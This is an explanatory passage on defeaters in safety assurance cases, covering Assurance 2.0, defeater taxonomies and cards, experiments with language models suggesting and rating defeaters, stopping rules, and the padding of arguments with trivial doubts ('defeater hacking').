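The steps between claims should be deductive, meaning that if the lower claims are true, the upper one must be too. This usually requires an extra "side claim". For example, an electrician argues that a new light is OK because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK, with the side claim that nothing else matters. If someone objects that the bulb could work today and burn out next week, the electrician has to revise the argument to cover how long the light will last.

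A side claim is a good place to look for defeaters. If developers argue that a detector is safe because it works in darkness, rain and glare, they need a side claim that no other condition matters. When they write this down, they will probably notice that they can't support it.

Assurance 2.0 separates claims about evidence into what the engineers measured and what they infer from it. For example, the engineers might infer the useful claim "the detector finds at least 98% of pedestrians at night" from the measured claim "the detector found 4,960 of 5,000 pedestrians". They make this inference by weighing the evidence as described in the previous section.

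Anyone who suspects a problem can attach a doubt to any part of the argument, even one as vague as "I think there's something missing here". The affected claim then counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top. This is stricter than GSN, which leaves experts to judge how far a successful challenge spreads. The case can't close until somebody deals with the doubt in one of three ways:

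- **They refute it.** The claim regains its support, and the doubt stays in the file as a comment for later readers.
- **They confirm it.** The developers then have to change the argument, and possibly the system.
- **They accept it as a residual risk.** They have to explain why it is tolerable, considering both how likely it is and how much harm it could do.

A false sub-claim leaves the claim above it unsupported but not necessarily false. If the argument is "the car is safe because the detector finds everyone and the brakes work", the argument fails when the detector misses people. The car might still be safe because a radar catches what the detector misses, but the developers would need to argue that instead.

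These rules prevent developers from quietly ignoring a doubt, but developers can still make a poor decision to accept one. A manager under pressure could label the absence of rainy nights a residual risk, add a brief note that rain is rare, and close the case.

### Unknown triggering conditions

Bloomfield and Rushby write that a case stops being indefeasible when there may be doubts that its authors don't know about. Taken literally, this rules out every safety case for a pedestrian detector in a city, because there may always be an unforeseen kind of clothing, weather or behaviour that makes the network miss someone.

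The 2024 version requires only that no *credible* new information would change the judgement. This is more realistic, but people who have never thought of umbrellas won't consider them a credible problem. They would sincerely judge the argument indefeasible and feel as sure of it as of one that had covered everything. Bloomfield and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say that confidence can be less than total even for an indefeasible claim, because the judgement may depend on a hazard analysis, "which can never be declared perfect".

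The best solution is probably to change the claim. Developers can't support the claim that they have found every triggering condition, but they might be able to support one that the undiscovered conditions together cause fewer than one dangerous miss in ten million kilometres. If somebody then crosses the road in a costume the network has never seen, this doesn't overturn the argument, which already allowed for some undiscovered conditions.

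Evidence for such a claim has to come from statistics, such as how often new kinds of triggering events still appear during test drives. In the earlier example, about 4% of future events would be of a new kind, which is too many to ignore unless most of those kinds are harmless. The developers would also need to drive the very long distances calculated earlier, on roads like those their customers will use. An indefeasible argument therefore seems attainable for a traffic-jam system with a narrow operating domain, but much less so for a driverless taxi in a new city.

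If the developers can't put a limit on the unknown conditions, they could still record them as a residual risk. But they would then be accepting a risk without knowing its size, and they should state this plainly in the safety case.

### Where defeaters come from

Checklists of past defeaters can help analysts find new ones. Some researchers use the wider term "assurance weakener" for anything that reduces confidence in a case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes a classification with four sources of weakness: faulty reasoning, chance variation, missing knowledge, and things nobody realises they don't know. It uses "defeater" only for faulty reasoning, which is narrower than the usual meaning.

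*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) searched 20 years of publications for defeaters in actual safety arguments. The researchers often found papers that presented part of an assurance case without mentioning any defeaters. Their final set had only six arguments from ten papers, including some of their own about small drones. They sorted the defeaters into seven broad categories, one of which covers logical fallacies and adopts the types from Greenwell and colleagues' list for reviewers.

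The other categories include problems that checking the logic would not reveal. Suppose a drone operator claims that the wind is within safe limits, based partly on a learned forecasting model. The claim could fail because the training data left out the wind around tall buildings, because the wind has changed since the forecast, or because the safe limit came from tests without turbulence. An analyst could ask similar questions about a pedestrian detector. But a list drawn from six arguments will have many gaps, and Gohar and colleagues warn that relying on published examples may reinforce familiar patterns and lead analysts to overlook new risks.

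Eliminative argumentation has also had some use in industry. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has an assurance case in this style for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams. BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products, prepared six assurance cases between 2010 and 2016 using GSN and Bayesian networks. It used eliminative induction for its 2018 certification because this let its engineers question the structure of the argument as well as the evidence. The company reports that the resulting case appears to be "more honest".

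It's encouraging that a company with a product to certify chose a method that exposes its weaknesses. But all six earlier cases had also satisfied the auditors, so passing an audit can't show which method is better. To find out, somebody would have to compare the flaws each method revealed in the same product.

### Recording defeaters on cards

A list of defeaters helps little if readers can't tell what they mean. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) found that several published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work". They reviewed 46 papers, derived 16 criteria for good documentation and designed a one-page card with six questions. One of their examples concerns a drone that must detect and avoid other aircraft while flying out of its pilot's sight.

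| Question | Main entries on the card |
|---|---|
| What is the problem? | The drone combines radar, a camera and position signals from other aircraft. When these disagree, it may switch back and forth between avoiding an object and ignoring it. |
| Why does it matter? | The argument assumes that several sensors are more reliable than one, but if they are badly calibrated, combining them can amplify their errors. |
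| Who examined it? | People with expertise in safety assurance, machine perception and flight regulations |
| When does it happen? | In mixed visibility, such as glare near the horizon. It appeared in 15% of 100 test missions. |
| Where does it happen? | In the software that combines the sensor data, during daytime flights |
| How can developers deal with it? | They can stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun. This isn't possible on every aircraft, and some risk of missing another aircraft remains. |

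The card makes the defeater much easier to challenge. Its full description lists partly hidden objects and radar clutter as possible causes of the disagreement, but keeping the camera away from the sun does nothing about radar clutter. A reviewer would probably miss this mismatch if the safety case contained only the phrase "unless the sensors disagree". The card also has a status (here "open") and a version number, so engineers who join the project later can see what happened to the problem.

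Gohar and colleagues have published 12 further cards for seven systems, but haven't yet tested whether others find the format useful. Filling in cards takes time, so developers could start with the defeaters they want to dismiss, because a bad reason for dismissing a defeater does the most damage if nobody writes it down.

### Experiments with language models

Language models can suggest defeaters quickly, but researchers disagree about which suggestions are good. *CoDefeater*, an early experiment from 2024, tested GPT-3.5 on two assurance cases. From CERN's case, the researchers took 61 claims and 103 defeaters that people had already identified. The other case, about whether a drone has enough battery charge to complete its mission, had 6 claims and 20 known defeaters. The model received one claim at a time, with no examples and no other information about the system.

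In both cases, the model fully identified more than half of the known defeaters, partly identified over a third, and missed fewer than 15%. It had trouble with defeaters that question an unstated assumption. For example, one of CERN's claims is that the system will react if it loses a 10 MHz signal. The human analysts asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, but the model didn't. This is a serious weakness, since the unstated assumptions in a safety argument are often the most dangerous ones.

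The model also suggested five plausible defeaters for the battery case that the analysts had overlooked. One was that the drone might use extra power dodging interference such as bird attacks, which do happen. Other suggestions were repetitive or far-fetched, including some about budget constraints. The researchers didn't report how many suggestions were useless. Without that number, a high score for finding known defeaters is hard to interpret, because a model that produces a long enough list will match most of them.

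Viger and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate 172 defeaters, 75 for an adaptive cruise control system and 97 for CERN's protection system. Two reviewers rated how well each defeater explained what the flaw was, where it was and why it mattered. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) reports that agreement between the reviewers, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. Kappa is 1 if two people always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance.

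Agreement was lowest for the reasons given in the cruise control case. One reviewer gave the top rating to 55 of the 75 reasons and the other to 50, but their ratings matched on only 42, when chance would have produced about 43 matches. The ratings therefore don't reliably show which of the model's reasons were good. They don't give a false alarm rate either, because a defeater can be specific and reasonable and still not apply to the system.

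Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to rate the defeaters automatically and report an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. This score seems to count a rating as correct if it matches either reviewer's, which is easy when one reviewer has chosen "generic" and the other "reasonable". The program scored between 0.43 and 0.69 when compared with each reviewer separately. It also gave the top rating to 169 of the 184 descriptions and reasons in its final test, so an engineer who used it to filter a long list would still have to read nearly everything.

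*LLMs as Judges* (2025) goes beyond finding defeaters and has language models review assurance cases, which it says no earlier approach had explored. Newer models will probably produce better defeaters, but researchers will have trouble measuring the improvement if experts can't agree on what a good defeater is. They could avoid this by checking what each suggestion leads to. For example, if a model's suggestion leads engineers to test the detector in the rain, the result will show whether the suggestion was right.

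Some of the suggestions in these experiments may belong in a hazard analysis instead. According to Rohlinger and colleagues, Graydon observed in 2025 that such work redefines defeaters as hazards or failure conditions rather than flaws in logic, and that a general search for defeaters may not replace safety analysis. Bird attacks, for example, are a danger to the drone that a thorough hazard analysis should have found before anyone wrote the safety argument. It's still useful that the model found them, but developers shouldn't skip the hazard analysis and rely on a search for defeaters instead.

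### Incomplete lists

Nobody can prove that a list of defeaters is complete. This is especially a problem for eliminative argumentation, because its conclusion depends on eliminating every reason for doubt. If developers list ten reasons why a detector might be unsafe and eliminate them all, it could still be unsafe for an eleventh reason they didn't list.

One reply is that every safety argument has this problem and that defeater analysis at least makes it visible. This is a good reply, although making the problem visible doesn't solve it. An argument that only cites good test results also assumes that nothing important is missing, but it doesn't state that assumption as a claim reviewers can challenge. In Hawkins and colleagues' confidence arguments, developers have to argue separately that they searched for doubts properly. A reviewer can then ask who took part, whether any of them had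 driven in heavy rain, and which methods they used.

Developers can also estimate a rough minimum for how many defeaters they have missed by comparing the lists of two separate teams, as with the reviewers who looked for fallacies.

### When to stop searching

Like the disputes in the previous section, a search for defeaters can go on indefinitely. Bloomfield and colleagues rule out pointless exchanges in which one person claims A, another claims "not A" and the first replies "not not A". Each reply should raise a different concern, usually by attacking a specific step in the objection.

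Engineers can stop examining a doubt by marking it "assumed OK", but this depends on the judgement of a person who may be tired of the exercise. Bloomfield and colleagues' method of estimating confidence suggests a more demanding rule. It adds up the doubts about the sub-claims to get a cautious estimate of the doubt about the claim above them. If a company will tolerate a total doubt of 5% and the argument depends on 50 separate claims, the average doubt about each can be at most 0.1%. The engineers could stop working on a branch once its doubt is that small, although few people can reliably tell a doubt of 0.1% from one of 1%.

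Developers could instead stop when new searches no longer find anything important. Suppose a serious defeater exists and each new group of reviewers has a 30% chance of finding it. The chance that two groups both miss it is 49% (0.7²). It takes nine groups to bring the chance of missing it below 5%, and more if the groups have similar backgrounds. Two reviews that find nothing are therefore a poor reason to stop when a defeater could kill people, though they may be enough for a minor function.

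### Trivial defeaters

A weak argument can look strong if the defeaters raised against it are trivial. Gohar and colleagues call this "defeater hacking" and acknowledge that their cards don't prevent it.

The danger is greatest when someone turns the count into a score. Graydon reviews a proposal by Duan and colleagues that converts the numbers of eliminated and remaining doubts into the two parameters of a Beta distribution, which Subjective Logic also uses. With nine doubts eliminated and one remaining, the distribution has a mean of 0.9. If the developers add 90 absurd doubts about memory errors and dismiss them all, the mean rises to 0.99, although they have learned nothing about the detector and have not resolved the one serious doubt.

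Goodenough and colleagues reply that developers wouldn't bother to list trivial doubts. That is a reasonable assumption about an engineer who wants to find problems, but much less convincing for a company that wants a certificate. A regulator can reduce the temptation to add trivial doubts by ignoring the count and asking for a short list of the most serious defeaters, with the evidence against each and the name of the person who accepted any that remain. The regulator should also ask what would reopen each one. For example, a company that dismissed rainy nights because its cars operated only in Phoenix has to reconsider that defeater before it launches in Seattle.
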